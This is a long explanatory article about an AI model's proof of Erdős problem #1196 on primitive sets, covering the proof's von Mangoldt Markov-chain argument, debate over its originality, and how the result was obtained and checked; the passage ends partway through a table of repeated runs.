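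The results that bear directly on #1196 start in 2018 and come from four people. Lichtman and Pomerance proved that the limit is greater than 0, using the sets of numbers with exactly k prime factors. Lichtman then showed in 2020 that the Erdős sums of these sets tend to 1, and later worked out the more precise formula with Gorodetsky and Wong. These papers confirmed that the limit could not be below 1, but only Lichtman's 2022 paper lowered the upper bound.

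Other people may have tried and published nothing, as often happens with a hard problem. Alexeev and colleagues called #1196 one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets when they announced their paper, so specialists probably knew of it. But the subject is small, and most of the people in its recent history worked on #164 or on numbers with a fixed number of prime factors.

In April 2026, Lichtman said he had worked on #1196 for seven years, which means he started in about 2019. Some accounts give four years instead, but that figure refers to #164. He began working on #164 in 2018, during his last year as an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and posted the proof in February 2022. Leiden Science Magazine's *A modest person, yet bold mathematician* also gives about four years for that proof. The two periods overlap because he was still working on #164 when he started on #1196.

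Lichtman worked on #164 part-time during those years. At Oxford, he mainly studied other questions about primes, and Maynard told Quanta Magazine that Lichtman had been thinking about #164 "quite a lot on the side". Lichtman later recalled that his mentors had advised him against spending time on it.

Carl Pomerance, Lichtman's adviser at Dartmouth, essentially came out of retirement to work with him, according to Lola Thompson, a former student of Pomerance's. After the AI's proof appeared, Lichtman wrote that he had often discussed #1196 with Maynard, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, and had consulted Pomerance, Andrew Granville, Kannan Soundararajan and Jacob Fox over the years. He didn't say how much time any of them spent on it. Still, several leading mathematicians had heard about the problem from the person who knew it best, which was not true of the forgotten questions that AI had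 answered over the winter.

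## How does the AI's proof work?

The proof uses random paths through the whole numbers. Each path starts at some number and repeatedly moves to a smaller divisor, as in 12 → 4 → 2 → 1. Every number on a path divides all the numbers before it, so a path can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The proof constructs the paths so that the quantity passing through each number n ≥ x is at least that number's weight, 1/(n log n), while the total quantity is only 1 + O(1/log x). Since no path passes through two members of the set, the Erdős sum can't exceed that total.

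Erdős's 1935 argument allows only one path from each number, while this proof allows many. The steps below follow the version that Alexeev and colleagues published, not the model's raw output.

### The same idea in a simpler setting

The *LYM inequality*, a classical theorem about families of sets, has a proof of the same kind. It is named after Lubell, Yamamoto and Meshalkin, who published versions of it between 1954 and 1966.

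Suppose you want to form as many committees as possible from four people, but no committee may contain all the members of another. The six possible pairs satisfy this rule. To see that you can't do better, suppose all four people start in a room and leave one at a time in random order. When two people remain, they are equally likely to be any of the six pairs, so each pair appears with probability 1/6. Each trio appears with probability 1/4, as does each person alone.

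The groups that appear during one run are nested, so at most one of them can be on your list of committees. The probabilities of the committees therefore add up to at most 1. Each probability is at least 1/6, so the list has at most six committees. The LYM inequality is the general statement that, for any number of people, these probabilities add up to at most 1.

The same argument works with the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, whose product is 210, in place of the four people. Each divisor of 210 corresponds to a group of these primes, and one divisor divides another exactly when the other's group contains all of its primes. Sending out a random person corresponds to dividing by a random prime. So a primitive set can contain at most six divisors of 210, and {6, 10, 14, 15, 21, 35} reaches that limit.

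In principle, this strategy can always give the best possible bound. Alexeev and colleagues use a theorem of Richard Stanley and linear programming duality to show that if the total weight of every primitive set is at most M, there is a random collection of paths, of total quantity M, that covers the weight of every number. But their proof doesn't specify which paths to use, and the difficulty in #1196 was finding paths simple enough to calculate with.

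This problem is harder than the committee problem in two ways. There is no largest whole number, so the paths can't all start from the same place. Also, choosing each prime factor with equal probability doesn't produce anything close to the weight 1/(n log n).

### The von Mangoldt function

The proof chooses its divisors using the *von Mangoldt function*, Λ. If q is a power of a prime p, including p itself, then Λ(q) = log p. For every other whole number, Λ(q) = 0. So Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) are all log 2, while Λ(6) is 0.

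The function is useful because its values at the divisors of any number n add up to log n. For n = 12, they are:

| Divisor q of 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Λ(q) | 0 | log 2 | log 3 | log 2 | 0 | 0 |

The total is log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. The divisor 2 accounts for the first factor of 2 in 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, and the divisor 4 accounts for the second. In general, if a prime p appears k times in the factorisation of n, then p, p², …, pᵏ all divide n, and each contributes log p. The proof uses unique factorisation here, since every whole number n has exactly one list of prime factors, and the logarithms of the factors on that list add up to log n.

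If you divide each Λ(q) by log n, the results add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The *von Mangoldt chain* moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n and stops when it reaches 1. It is a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now.

From 12, the chain moves to 6 with probability log 2/log 12 ≈ 0.279, to 4 with probability log 3/log 12 ≈ 0.442, and to 3 with probability 0.279 again. Five complete paths are possible:

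| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12 → 3 → 1 | 0.279 |
| 12 → 4 → 2 → 1 | 0.221 |
| 12 → 4 → 1 | 0.221 |
| 12 → 6 → 2 → 1 | 0.171 |
| 12 → 6 → 3 → 1 | 0.108 |

The set {4, 6} is primitive, so no path of the chain visits both members. Starting from 12, the chain visits 4 with probability 0.442 and 6 with probability 0.279. These add up to 0.721, and the remaining 0.279 is the probability that the chain jumps from 12 straight to 3. The sum can exceed 1 when a set is not primitive. For {4, 12} it is 1.442, because every path starts at 12 and some also visit 4.

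For a primitive set, the probabilities of visiting its members add up to at most 1, wherever the chain starts. This is the only step of the proof that uses the fact that the set is primitive.

### Choosing where the paths start

Let A be a primitive set whose members are all at least x. It is enough to prove the bound when the members also lie below some limit X, because the final bound doesn't depend on X and so carries over to infinite sets.

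The proof places a starting mass b(n) at each whole number n from x to X. You can think of the mass as a quantity of paths that begin at n. The total doesn't have to be 1. The mass then moves downwards according to the probabilities of the von Mangoldt chain, and some of it passes through each smaller number. Each path meets A at most once, so

(total mass passing through members of A) ≤ (total starting mass).

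If the mass passing through every n from x to X is exactly 1/(n log n), the left side is the Erdős sum f(A). The starting masses are chosen from the top down to make this true.

A number above X/2 has no larger multiple up to X, so no mass can reach it from above. Its starting mass has to be its full weight, 1/(n log n). A smaller number already receives some mass from its multiples, and its starting mass only needs to make up the difference:

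b(n) = 1/(n log n) − the sum over q of [1/(nq log(nq))] × [Λ(q)/log(nq)].

The sum runs over all q ≥ 2 with nq ≤ X. The first bracket is the mass passing through the multiple nq, and the second is the probability of moving from nq to n.

For example, if X = 12, the number 12 starts with a mass of 1/(12 log 12) ≈ 0.0335. A fraction 0.279 of that mass, about 0.0094, moves to 6. The weight of 6 is about 0.0930, so another 0.0837 must start at 6.

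### Why the starting masses are never negative

This method would fail if some number received more mass from its multiples than its own weight. Its starting mass would then have to be negative, and the inequality above would no longer follow. So for every n the proof needs

the sum over q of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) ≤ 1/log n.

Here log²(nq) means the square of log(nq). The sum can include every q, because the limit X only removes terms. Mathematicians call a weight that satisfies this inequality *sub-invariant* for the chain.

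An estimate of Mertens, different from the one behind Erdős's argument, suggests why the two sides should be close. It says that the sum of Λ(q)/q over all q up to t is log t + O(1), where O(1) is an error that stays below a fixed constant. The sum of 1/q over the same range is also log t + O(1). So although Λ(q) jumps about from one number to the next, over long ranges it behaves as if it were always 1. Replacing Λ(q) with 1 and the sum with an integral gives

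∫₁^∞ dt/(t log²(nt)) = 1/log n,

which is the right side of the inequality.

But an approximation isn't enough, because the left side must never be larger, even slightly. To prove this, Alexeev and colleagues use the formula

1/log²(a) = ∫₀^∞ u a⁻ᵘ du.

With a = nq, the left side of the inequality becomes

∫₀^∞ u n⁻ᵘ S(u) du, where S(u) is the sum of Λ(q)/q¹⁺ᵘ over all q.

S(u) is never larger than 1/u. If you replace it with 1/u, the two factors of u cancel and the integral becomes ∫₀^∞ n⁻ᵘ du, which equals 1/log n.

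The paper gets the bound on S(u) from a stronger one, S(u) ≤ log 2/(2ᵘ − 1). This is equivalent to the known fact that the alternating sum

η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + …

never decreases as s increases above 1. Alexeev and colleagues include a short proof by probability. They write η(s) as the average value of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where X is now a random positive number from a gamma distribution with parameter s. Raising s has the same effect as adding another random positive number to X, which can only increase the average.

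The stronger bound also implies that if n = 2ᴸ, the mass arriving from n's multiples is at most L/(L + ½) of n's weight. For 1,024 = 2¹⁰, this limit is about 95%, so at least about 5% of the weight comes from paths that start at 1,024.

### Counting the paths

The Erdős sum is now at most the total starting mass, which remains to be calculated. Every path starts at x or above and ends at 1, so it crosses from x or above to below x exactly once. The total starting mass therefore equals the total mass that crosses.

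Consider the paths that land on a particular n below x when they cross. They come from multiples nq with nq ≥ x. Adding up the mass from all these multiples, and then over all n, gives

f(A) ≤ the sum over n < x of (1/n) × [the sum over q ≥ x/n of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq))].

Dropping the limit X has added some extra terms to the right side, so the inequality still holds.

Mertens' estimate now gives the size of the sum in square brackets. It is close to

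∫ dt/(t log²(nt)), taken from t = x/n to infinity, which equals 1/log x.

The answer doesn't depend on n, because n multiplied by the lower limit x/n is always x. Each n below x therefore receives a mass of about 1/(n log x). The sum of 1/n over all n below x is log x + O(1), so the total is about

(1/log x) × log x = 1.

The error in the square brackets is O(1/log² x). Multiplying it by the sum of 1/n leaves an error of O(1/log x), and so does the O(1) in that sum. This proves the theorem:

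f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

Alexeev and colleagues report that Nat Sothanaphan, using GPT, analysed a variant of this argument and found that the excess over 1 is at most γ/log x + O(1/log² x), where γ is Euler's constant. When x is a million, the first term is about 0.042. They expect the true excess to shrink faster, but the von Mangoldt chain may not be the right tool to prove it. Some of its paths jump over a primitive set without meeting it, as 12 → 3 → 1 does with {4, 6}, but the proof still counts those paths in the total.

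### The same proof as a flow

You can also describe the proof without random paths, as a network with flow from each number to its divisors. Alexeev and colleagues set the flow from nq to n to Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)). The total flow out of n is exactly 1/(n log n), because the values of Λ at the divisors of n add up to log n. By Mertens' estimate, the total flow into n is almost the same, differing by at most a constant times 1/(n log² n).

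The proof uses the set D of all numbers that are at least x and divide some member of A, including the members themselves. For example, if x = 4 and A = {12, 18, 20}, then D = {4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 18, 20}.

All the flow into a member a of A comes from outside D. If any of it came from a multiple aq inside D, then aq would divide some member b of A, so a would also divide b, which can't happen in a primitive set. The flow into D is therefore at least f(A), apart from the small errors.

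The flow out of D can only go to numbers below x, because dividing a number in D gives another divisor of a member of A, which is still in D unless it is smaller than x. The last section's calculation shows that the total flow across x is 1 + O(1/log x).

At each number in D, inflow and outflow nearly balance. The errors at all numbers from x upwards add up to only O(1/log x), so the flow into D can exceed the flow out by at most that much. This again gives f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

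The flow version doesn't require showing that the starting masses are never negative. It uses only the size of the imbalance at each number, regardless of whether more flows in or out. A commenter on Bloom's page for the problem pointed out that Λ serves two independent purposes in this proof. It makes the outflow from every number exact, and it gives the right total at the boundary.

### A weight that adds up to at most 1

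The weight 1/(n log n) is only nearly in balance under the von Mangoldt chain. A slightly different weight balances exactly, and leads to a bound with no error term. For n > 1 it is

ν(n) = log n × ∫₁^∞ ds/(ζ(s) nˢ),

where ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … is the Riemann zeta function. For n = 1, the weight is 1. Tao conjectured that such a weight existed and George Lowther proved it, while Will Sawin and Barreto independently found the formula.

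We can check the balance by adding up ν(nq) × Λ(q)/log(nq) over all q. The factor log(nq) cancels, and the sum over q turns 1/ζ(s) inside the integral into its derivative. Integrating by parts then gives ν(n).

For large n, this weight is close to the original one. Most of the integral comes from values of s just above 1, where 1/ζ(s) is approximately s − 1. Putting s − 1 in its place gives 1/(n log n), and a more careful calculation gives

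ν(n) = (1 − 2γ/log n + O(1/log² n)) × 1/(n log n).

Because the balance is exact, it is possible to run the chain backwards. Mass that used to move from nq down to n now moves from n up to nq. If the reversed chain starts at 1, it visits each n with probability exactly ν(n). Its path still meets a primitive set at most once, so for every primitive set A,

the sum of ν(a) over all members a of A ≤ 1.

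There is no threshold x here, so the set can include small numbers. This is consistent with the primes having an Erdős sum of 1.6366, because the new weight is much smaller than the old one for small numbers. The new weight is always below 1/n for n > 1, so the prime 2 counts for less than 0.5, compared with 0.72 in the Erdős sum.

For primitive sets of large numbers, the two weights nearly agree, so the inequality gives another proof of #1196. It shows that the Erdős sum exceeds 1 by at most 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x). The leading term is twice the one Sothanaphan found. When all the members are above 1,000, the exact formula for ν gives an upper bound of about 1.16 for the sum.

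### Why the factor e^γ disappears

The older method uses a process that Alexeev and colleagues call the Mertens chain, which divides out the largest prime factor. The process can also run upwards from 1, multiplying by primes in increasing order, with repeats allowed. This reversed version visits n with probability equal to the density of n's family in Erdős's argument.

Both reversed chains therefore give a probability of visiting each number. The table compares these probabilities with the weight 1/(n log n), so a value of 1 would be a perfect match:

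| Number | Mertens chain | Von Mangoldt chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,009 (prime) | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 2,018 = 2 × 1,009 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 1,024 = 2¹⁰ | 6.93 | 0.86 |

The Mertens chain visits 1,024 almost seven times as often as the proof requires, but visits 1,009 only a little more than half as often as required. Extra visits to 1,024 don't help a set made of numbers like 1,009, so you have to increase the total quantity of paths until even the least visited numbers have enough to cover their weight. For large primes the value in the table approaches 1/e^γ ≈ 0.561, so the total has to grow by a factor of e^γ ≈ 1.781, which is the old bound.

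The von Mangoldt chain visits numbers of similar size about equally often, whatever their prime factors are. Its values approach 1 as the numbers grow, so in the limit no increase is needed.

The difference comes from how the two chains divide. Alexeev and colleagues explain that repeatedly removing the largest prime factor tends to leave numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than usual for their size. The von Mangoldt chain favours large primes but doesn't always remove them first. From 2,018, it divides by 1,009 with probability 0.909 and by 2 with probability 0.091, whereas the Mertens chain always divides by 1,009.

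This also avoids the obstacle Lichtman identified in 2022. The older method's path from 30 never reaches 10, but the von Mangoldt chain moves from 30 to 6, 10 or 15, with probabilities 0.473, 0.323 and 0.204. More generally, the chain can reach any divisor of its starting number, so it uses all the divisibility relations that a primitive set must avoid.

Some chains with this property work less neatly. Commenters on Bloom's page discussed a chain that removes one prime at a time, choosing p with probability log p/log n multiplied by the number of times p divides n. This chain seems simpler, and it never skips the set of numbers with exactly k prime factors. Barreto found a weight that balances exactly under it, but the formula divides by j! for every prime that appears j times in n. The weight of 1,024, which is 2^10, is therefore divided by 10!, or about 3.6 million, so it is far from 1/(n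 log n).

Another commenter explained why the von Mangoldt chain avoids this problem. The mass that n receives from a multiple nq depends on Λ(q) and on the size and weight of nq. If the weight depends only on size, the total mass arriving at n depends only on the size of n, not on its prime factors. In the chain that removes single primes, the probability of moving from np to n also depends on how many times p divides n. The commenter suspected that the single-prime chain also has a balanced weight close to 1/(n log n), but that there may be no simple formula for it.

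## How new was the idea, and what had earlier work missed?

The main ingredients of the proof were decades old, but nobody had combined them to bound an Erdős sum. Alexeev and colleagues write that the method "seems to have been overlooked" since Erdős's 1935 paper. Experts agreed that earlier work had taken a less useful first step, but they described that step differently, and press reports contradicted one another about it.

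### The usual opening

In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao said that the people who had studied the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had all started with the same standard sequence of moves, as if there were "some kind of mental block".

In a post on X, Lichtman compared the proof to a new chess opening. People had studied the main openings thoroughly, he wrote, but AI had found one they had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". In his account, the usual first step was to pass from analysis to probability, which was so natural that people missed the option of keeping the analytic formulas and using the von Mangoldt function.

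The probability he meant is in Erdős's 1935 argument, which replaces the weight of each member a with a multiple of the density of a's family. If you pick a very large whole number at random and list its prime factors in increasing order, the list starts with 2 half the time. After a first 2, the next factor is 3 with probability 1/6, because the rest of the number must be odd (1/2) and divisible by 3 (1/3). So the list starts with 2, 3 with probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, which is the density of 6's family. Lichtman had already noted in his 2022 paper that this probabilistic reading was implicit in Erdős's argument.

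Lichtman's remark that the AI had found a proof from "The Book" referred to the short, elegant argument, though he thought the model's writing was poor. When he mentioned it to Bloom, Bloom replied, "perhaps the first Book Proof from AI?" Lichtman is involved with Math Inc., an AI startup whose system Gauss produced a Lean version of the proof, and some online commenters were wary of his praise because of this.

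### Did the AI avoid probability or introduce it?

Physics World reported that the model had found an alternative to Erdős's "probability-theory-based framing of the problem". heise online's *Creative solution* reported almost the opposite, that the model had brought tools from probability theory to the problem by proposing to use Markov chains.

Both reports are partly right. The model wrote its proof analytically, using sums involving the von Mangoldt function, and readers then recognised a Markov chain in it. When Alexeev and colleagues announced their paper, they credited the AI-assisted proofs with the switch to the von Mangoldt chain, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". Tao wrote on the forum that the AI's paper had "inadvertently" brought out the connection with Markov processes.

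Physics World's description therefore suits the wording of the original proof, and heise online's suits the published version. But Erdős's conjecture itself is about a weighted sum, and probability came in only through his method. The model's work also involved probability. A commenter on Bloom's page read the published summary of its reasoning and found that it had considered random chains early on.

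The proof can also be written as a flow between numbers, without randomness, so calling it probabilistic is largely a choice of language. The mathematical difference from earlier work is how much information the argument uses about each number.

### One prime factor or all of them

Tao's first attempt to describe this difference didn't hold up. After reading ten further runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem, he wrote on the forum that the literature had settled on "a somewhat suboptimal approach" that began by moving the problem to a continuous setting, while the AI runs kept it discrete and used tools related to the LYM inequality. heise online quoted this explanation but not the exchange that followed.

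Another commenter replied that Erdős's argument was already discrete. It divides the whole numbers up to some limit among the members of a finite primitive set, and Lichtman's later work builds on it. The commenter knew of one paper that moved to a continuous setting. In it, Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong used a k-fold integral to estimate the Erdős sum of the numbers with exactly k prime factors. Their estimate for those sets is better than any the Markov chain method can give, so the continuous setting could hardly be the problem.

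The commenter thought the old approach was "too discrete" because it divides numbers into separate groups when it should work with functions on numbers. For example, Erdős's argument puts 30 entirely in the family of 6, whereas the von Mangoldt chain can move from 30 to 6, 10 or 15.

Tao then explained that he had meant "Archimedean" versus "arithmetic". Archimedean information about a number is its size, and arithmetic information is its prime factors. Earlier arguments tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, whereas the new methods had to track all its prime factors.

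For example, 11 × 1,009 and 12 × 1,009 are close in size and have the same largest prime factor, so the older method gives them almost the same weight. But the first has 4 divisors and the second has 12, which strongly affects what other numbers can join each one in a primitive set. In the von Mangoldt chain, each step depends on all of the current number's prime factors.

Lichtman replied that this was "exactly my thoughts in different language". His own plan to follow the k largest prime factors might have captured the same information as k grew, but an optimisation problem stood in its way. He called that problem a "Gordian knot", which the new approach had cut.

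### Why the old opening needed to change

Erdős's argument could not reach 1 by itself, because its limit of about 1.781 is the best possible for L-primitive sets, in which no member belongs to another member's family. Lichtman proved this in 2022 by constructing L-primitive sets of large numbers with Erdős sums close to that limit.

The construction uses a small positive number v, such as 0.2, and a prime factor p of a large whole number n. This p must be much larger than the prime factors below it, meaning that their product, counting repeats, is at most pᵛ. A 1977 theorem of Bovey implies that almost every large n has many such primes. The number b is the largest of them times all the smaller prime factors of n, again counting repeats. The prime factors of b come first in n's list, so n is in b's family.

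For n = 2 × 1,009 × 10,007, the prime 1,009 qualifies because 2 is less than 1,009^0.2 ≈ 3.99. The prime 10,007 doesn't, because 2 × 1,009 = 2,018 is more than 10,007^0.2 ≈ 6.3. So b = 2,018.

Collecting the values of b for almost all large n, and discarding any that belong to the family of another, leaves an L-primitive set. Its families cover almost all whole numbers, so their densities add up to 1. Erdős's argument replaces log b with log P(b), where P(b) is the largest prime factor of b. Since b is at most P(b)^(1+v), this increases the weight by a factor of at most 1 + v. The Erdős sum is therefore at least about 1.781/(1 + v), which is 1.484 for v = 0.2 and approaches 1.781 as v shrinks.

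A primitive set can't do this. If it consists of composites this close to prime, Lichtman's √v bound limits its families to about 45% of the whole numbers when v = 0.2.

Alexeev and colleagues remark that, in retrospect, this result helps explain why it was useful to move away from the largest-prime method, but it doesn't identify a replacement. Lichtman still made progress with the old opening by adding the second-largest prime, which gave him the 1.399 limit and a proof of #164.

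### What already existed

Tao wrote on the forum that the literature contained "hints and precursors" of the link with Markov processes, visible in retrospect. The closest is Erdős's own argument, which has the same outline as the new proof but uses a different chain. Alexeev and colleagues show that replacing the von Mangoldt chain and its weight with the Mertens chain and its weight in one version of the new proof gives the 1.781 limit. Before 2026, number theorists had not explicitly described the older argument as a Markov chain, so it was less obvious that one could try a different chain.

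Combinatorics already had a similar method. David Lubell published his short proof of the LYM inequality in 1966, the same year that Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi made their conjecture. Alexeev and colleagues say that their arguments can be viewed as generalisations of Lubell's. The connection with primitive sets was also known. In 2022 Lichtman pointed out that a primitive set is an *antichain*, a collection in which no two members are comparable under some ordering, here divisibility. He also described divisibility chains as the dual notion.

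But Lichtman used those chains for another question, about how dense an infinite divisibility chain a large set of numbers must contain. The three Hungarians had proved a bound for that problem in 1966 and conjectured that it could be improved by a factor of e^γ. Erdős's argument misses the limit in #1196 by the same factor.

Another precursor is the *Ramaré identity*, which number theorists use to study multiplicative functions on short intervals. A function f is multiplicative if f(mn) = f(m)f(n) whenever m and n have no common factor. The identity splits each number's contribution equally among its distinct prime factors. For 12, half goes through 2 × 6 and half through 3 × 4. A commenter on Bloom's page noted that this corresponds to a Markov chain that divides a number by one of its distinct prime factors, each chosen with equal probability. This chain gives the LYM inequality when it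 starts from a product of distinct primes, but it would not have solved #1196 because it comes nowhere near preserving the weight 1/(n log n).

Probabilists had also studied random whole numbers through their prime factors. For any s above 1, the *zeta distribution* gives each positive whole number n a probability proportional to 1/nˢ, which makes the exponents in n's prime factorisation independent of one another. Another commenter explained that Richard Arratia, Andrew Barbour and others had analysed these distributions for one value of s at a time. The new step linked the distributions for all values of s into a single divisibility chain.

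To do this, you give each prime p an endless list of independent random numbers, each of which is at least s with probability p⁻ˢ. The exponent of p is the number of entries before the first one below s. If the list for 2 starts 1.4, 1.9, 0.3, the exponent of 2 is 2 until s passes 1.4, then drops straight to 0. As s increases, the exponents can only fall, so each new number divides the one before. The steps follow the von Mangoldt chain, and in the example one step divides the number by 4. Alexeev and colleagues report that this construction was implicit in several proofs from the additional GPT-5.4 runs.

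The von Mangoldt function and the identity behind the chain are standard. Scientific American described the formula as well known in related areas but never before applied to this type of question. Earlier work lacked a random chain that almost preserves the weight 1/(n log n) and is simple enough to calculate with.

### Was the proof original?

Tao told Scientific American that the problem was "maybe easier than expected". Lichtman wrote that the proof looks strikingly compact once you have seen it, but that its construction is "quite special among many similar variations". At first, the forum discussion supported this view, because the weights people calculated for some similar chains were much less regular.

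Later evidence favours Tao's view. Most of the additional AI runs produced proofs with random chains, and none of them highlighted the von Mangoldt chain. Alexeev and colleagues found another proof of the original conjecture, though without the 1/log x rate, using a chain on odd numbers that removes one prime at a time, with probabilities adjusted to favour small primes. The hard part therefore seems to have been deciding to look for a suitable random chain, since several constructions work after that.

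Lichtman later said he would call the proof "clever" rather than "original". One participant in an online discussion dismissed the distinction. Another defended it, arguing that mathematical research also involves inventing definitions and formalisms, so it is reasonable to reserve "original" for work that introduces new concepts, and the first participant then agreed.

By that standard, the AI's proof falls short, because it relied on a known function and a known identity, and people developed the general framework afterwards. François Charton, an AI engineer at the startup AxiomMath, made a similar distinction. He told Physics World that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" for AI, but he thought models could discover surprising relations that might lead a mathematician to a breakthrough. That is close to what happened with #1196.

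The proof is original if originality includes the unexpected use of a known tool. Specialists worked from Erdős's argument for 90 years, and the von Mangoldt function was available the whole time. Alexeev and colleagues call the switch to the von Mangoldt chain "the key innovation".

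## How did the model find the proof, and what did people add?

GPT-5.4 Pro produced its proof in a single run, from a prompt with no mathematical hints. The public record doesn't show how the model came to use the von Mangoldt function. When a research consultancy repeated the experiment ten times, eight runs produced a claimed proof, so Price's result was not a one-off. People still had to work out what the model's original text meant, check the proof, and explain why it worked.

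### The prompt

Price's conversation with the model is public, and a reader copied the prompt into pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The prompt is about 50 words long, excluding the statement of the problem. Price told the model not to search the internet and presented the task as a test of how well it could write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". Price asked for a full proof or disproof that didn't rest on unproved assumptions, and ended by reminding the model that the argument might need creative and novel elements.

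The prompt contains no lemma, earlier bound or suggested method. Physics World reported that Price entered the problem "without other information", which is true of the mathematics, but the prompt also included encouragement. Price didn't mention that the problem was open. This fits what Price and Barreto had noticed in December, when GPT-5.2 made little progress on problems they described as unsolved.

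Some readers wondered whether the prompt's request for creativity had helped, but nobody in the thread compared runs with and without it. Several people tried the prompt themselves. One got a claimed proof with the same 1/log x rate from the newer GPT-5.5 Pro in 17 minutes, while another didn't get close to a proof with the free version of ChatGPT. A third got an answer after 20 minutes but couldn't tell whether it was correct. These attempts are weak evidence about the original run, because the proof had already been public for days.

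Alexeev and colleagues call the original run "autonomous" without defining the word, but they use it in contrast to other work in the same paper. They list the mathematical ideas that people gave the model for their new proof of #164, including the choice of chain, but list none for #1196. Price wrote on the forum that #1196 took one prompt, whereas #851 took more than 20 follow-up messages and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning.

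### What the reasoning summary shows

The model spent 80 minutes and 17 seconds on the problem before it answered. ChatGPT shows only a summary of the model's reasoning. One commenter on Bloom's page for the problem thought the full text was hidden mainly for commercial reasons, since competitors could use it to train their own models.

Tao described the summary on the forum. Early on, the model proposed controlling a primitive set with a random chain, as in the proof of the LYM inequality, which is the idea behind the final proof. About halfway through, it seemed to drop this idea and try quite different ones, at one point looking for counterexamples to the conjecture. It then returned to random chains, but with weights resembling those in Erdős's 1935 argument.

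Those weights lead to the old limit of 1.781, so the model still needed a different chain to reach 1. The final proof depends on the von Mangoldt function, but Tao found that the function does not appear in the summary, so the model must have introduced it at a point the summary leaves out. Tao called the process "quite chaotic", with many dead ends, but added that many mathematicians' early thoughts about a problem are probably just as chaotic.

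Tao wanted to know where the idea of using the von Mangoldt function had first come up, and why the model had kept it after dropping so many others. He considered the second question just as important, because solving a problem requires recognising a good idea among many bad ones as well as having it. The summary shows little of this filtering, but the model did pick out a workable idea and carry out the remaining technical steps.

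### Asking the model afterwards

A computer scientist on the forum tried to answer these questions by continuing Price's conversation with GPT-5.4 Pro. He asked it to trace where each part of its solution had come from, using prompts written by GPT-5.4 Thinking. Tao found the result "somewhat helpful" but inconclusive about the most critical steps.

The computer scientist then asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to investigate further, using Tao's two questions as a guide. Its analysis did not locate when the von Mangoldt function first appeared, but it suggested that the idea had survived because its defects were "more repairable" than those of its rivals. Whenever the successful approach seemed flawed, the model could test the concern with a small check, and the check passed. An approach based on each number's smallest prime factor kept running into the same obstacle, even after several repairs.

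This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with the full reasoning. A language model can write a convincing account of how it reached an answer even if the account is inaccurate. It is also unclear how much of its hidden reasoning GPT-5.4 Pro could still access when it answered the later questions.

Tao tentatively suggested that these models are good at explaining narratives that people have already written, but still weak at developing a strategy and constructing a new, coherent narrative. He thought this might also be why AI-generated proofs, including this one, cover routine steps at such length and don't emphasise the most original ones.

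### Was the model lucky?

Before he read the reasoning summary, Tao suggested that the AI was "lucky" to find "the one approach that actually worked". He had just seen Barreto's weight for the chain that removes one prime at a time, and that weight was too irregular to prove #1196. Tao wondered whether the model had tried many similar chains by brute force until one worked.

Another commenter replied that the von Mangoldt chain's success was "not exactly luck", because the chain suits a weight that depends only on a number's size. The commenter still suspected that the model had needed some luck to find the chain, because AI didn't perform well enough on similar problems for anyone to expect such a find every time.

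A different reply explained how the choice could have come about. Its author had asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to reconstruct the reasoning behind the proof. Suppose you want a chain that moves from n to n/q, and you give each possible divisor q a score w(q). To turn the scores into probabilities, you divide them by C(n), the sum of w(q) over all divisors q of n. The weight 1/(n log n) is then sub-invariant if, for every m,

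log m × the sum over q of w(q)/(q log(mq) C(mq)) ≤ 1.

The difficult part is C(mq), which could depend on the prime factors of mq in a complicated way. GPT-5.4 Thinking strongly favoured setting C(mq) = log(mq), because otherwise the sum "has no reason to simplify".

That choice determines all the scores. The scores of the divisors of n must now add up to log n for every n, and you can work them out one at a time:

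- For n = 1, the only divisor is 1, so w(1) = log 1 = 0.
- For n = 2 and n = 3, this leaves w(2) = log 2 and w(3) = log 3.
- For n = 4, the divisor 2 already supplies log 2, so w(4) = log 4 − log 2 = log 2.
- For n = 6, the divisors 2 and 3 already supply log 2 + log 3 = log 6, so w(6) = 0.

Continuing in this way gives the von Mangoldt function Λ at every number. So someone who is already looking for a random chain, and wants the formula to simplify, can reach Λ directly, though this is much easier when you already know the answer. The commenter admitted that these reasons were "rather ad hoc" and could only suggest that GPT-5.4 Pro might have done something similar.

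The discussion also led Tao to drop his idea that only one approach worked. A chain can have many balanced weights, and Tao came to agree that the single-prime chain should also have a balanced weight close to 1/(n log n), though perhaps with a messy formula. The two chains differ only at numbers with a repeated prime factor, such as 12. From 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, they make the same moves with the same probabilities. The large prime factors of a typical large number each appear once, so the two chains nearly always behave alike.

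Luck could also have played a part because people were running thousands of attempts on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes. Tao suggested that the reasoning summary might lack a coherent strategy because there wasn't one, and that the successes might come from "throwing things repeatedly at the wall". To test this, he proposed running the model again on #1196 without internet access. He asked anyone who did so to announce the experiment in advance and commit to reporting the results, good or bad.

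### Ten more runs

Arb Research, a consultancy, gave Tao the output of ten separate runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on #1196. As in Price's prompt, the instructions asked the model not to search the internet. Gavin Leech of Arb later supplied the running times, and a commenter posted them with the length of each answer:

| Run | Time | Length of answer (bytes) | Claimed a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 min 11 s | 6,826 | No |
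| 2 | 58 min 55 s | 5,477 | Yes |
| 3 | 57 min 4 s | 4,318 | Yes |
| 4 | 52 min 10 s | 4,502 | Yes |
| 5 | 53 min 23 s | 4,060 | Yes |
| 6 | 47 min 23 s | 4,920 | Yes |
| 7 | 67 min 27 s | 4,933 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 min 11 s | 8,780 | No |
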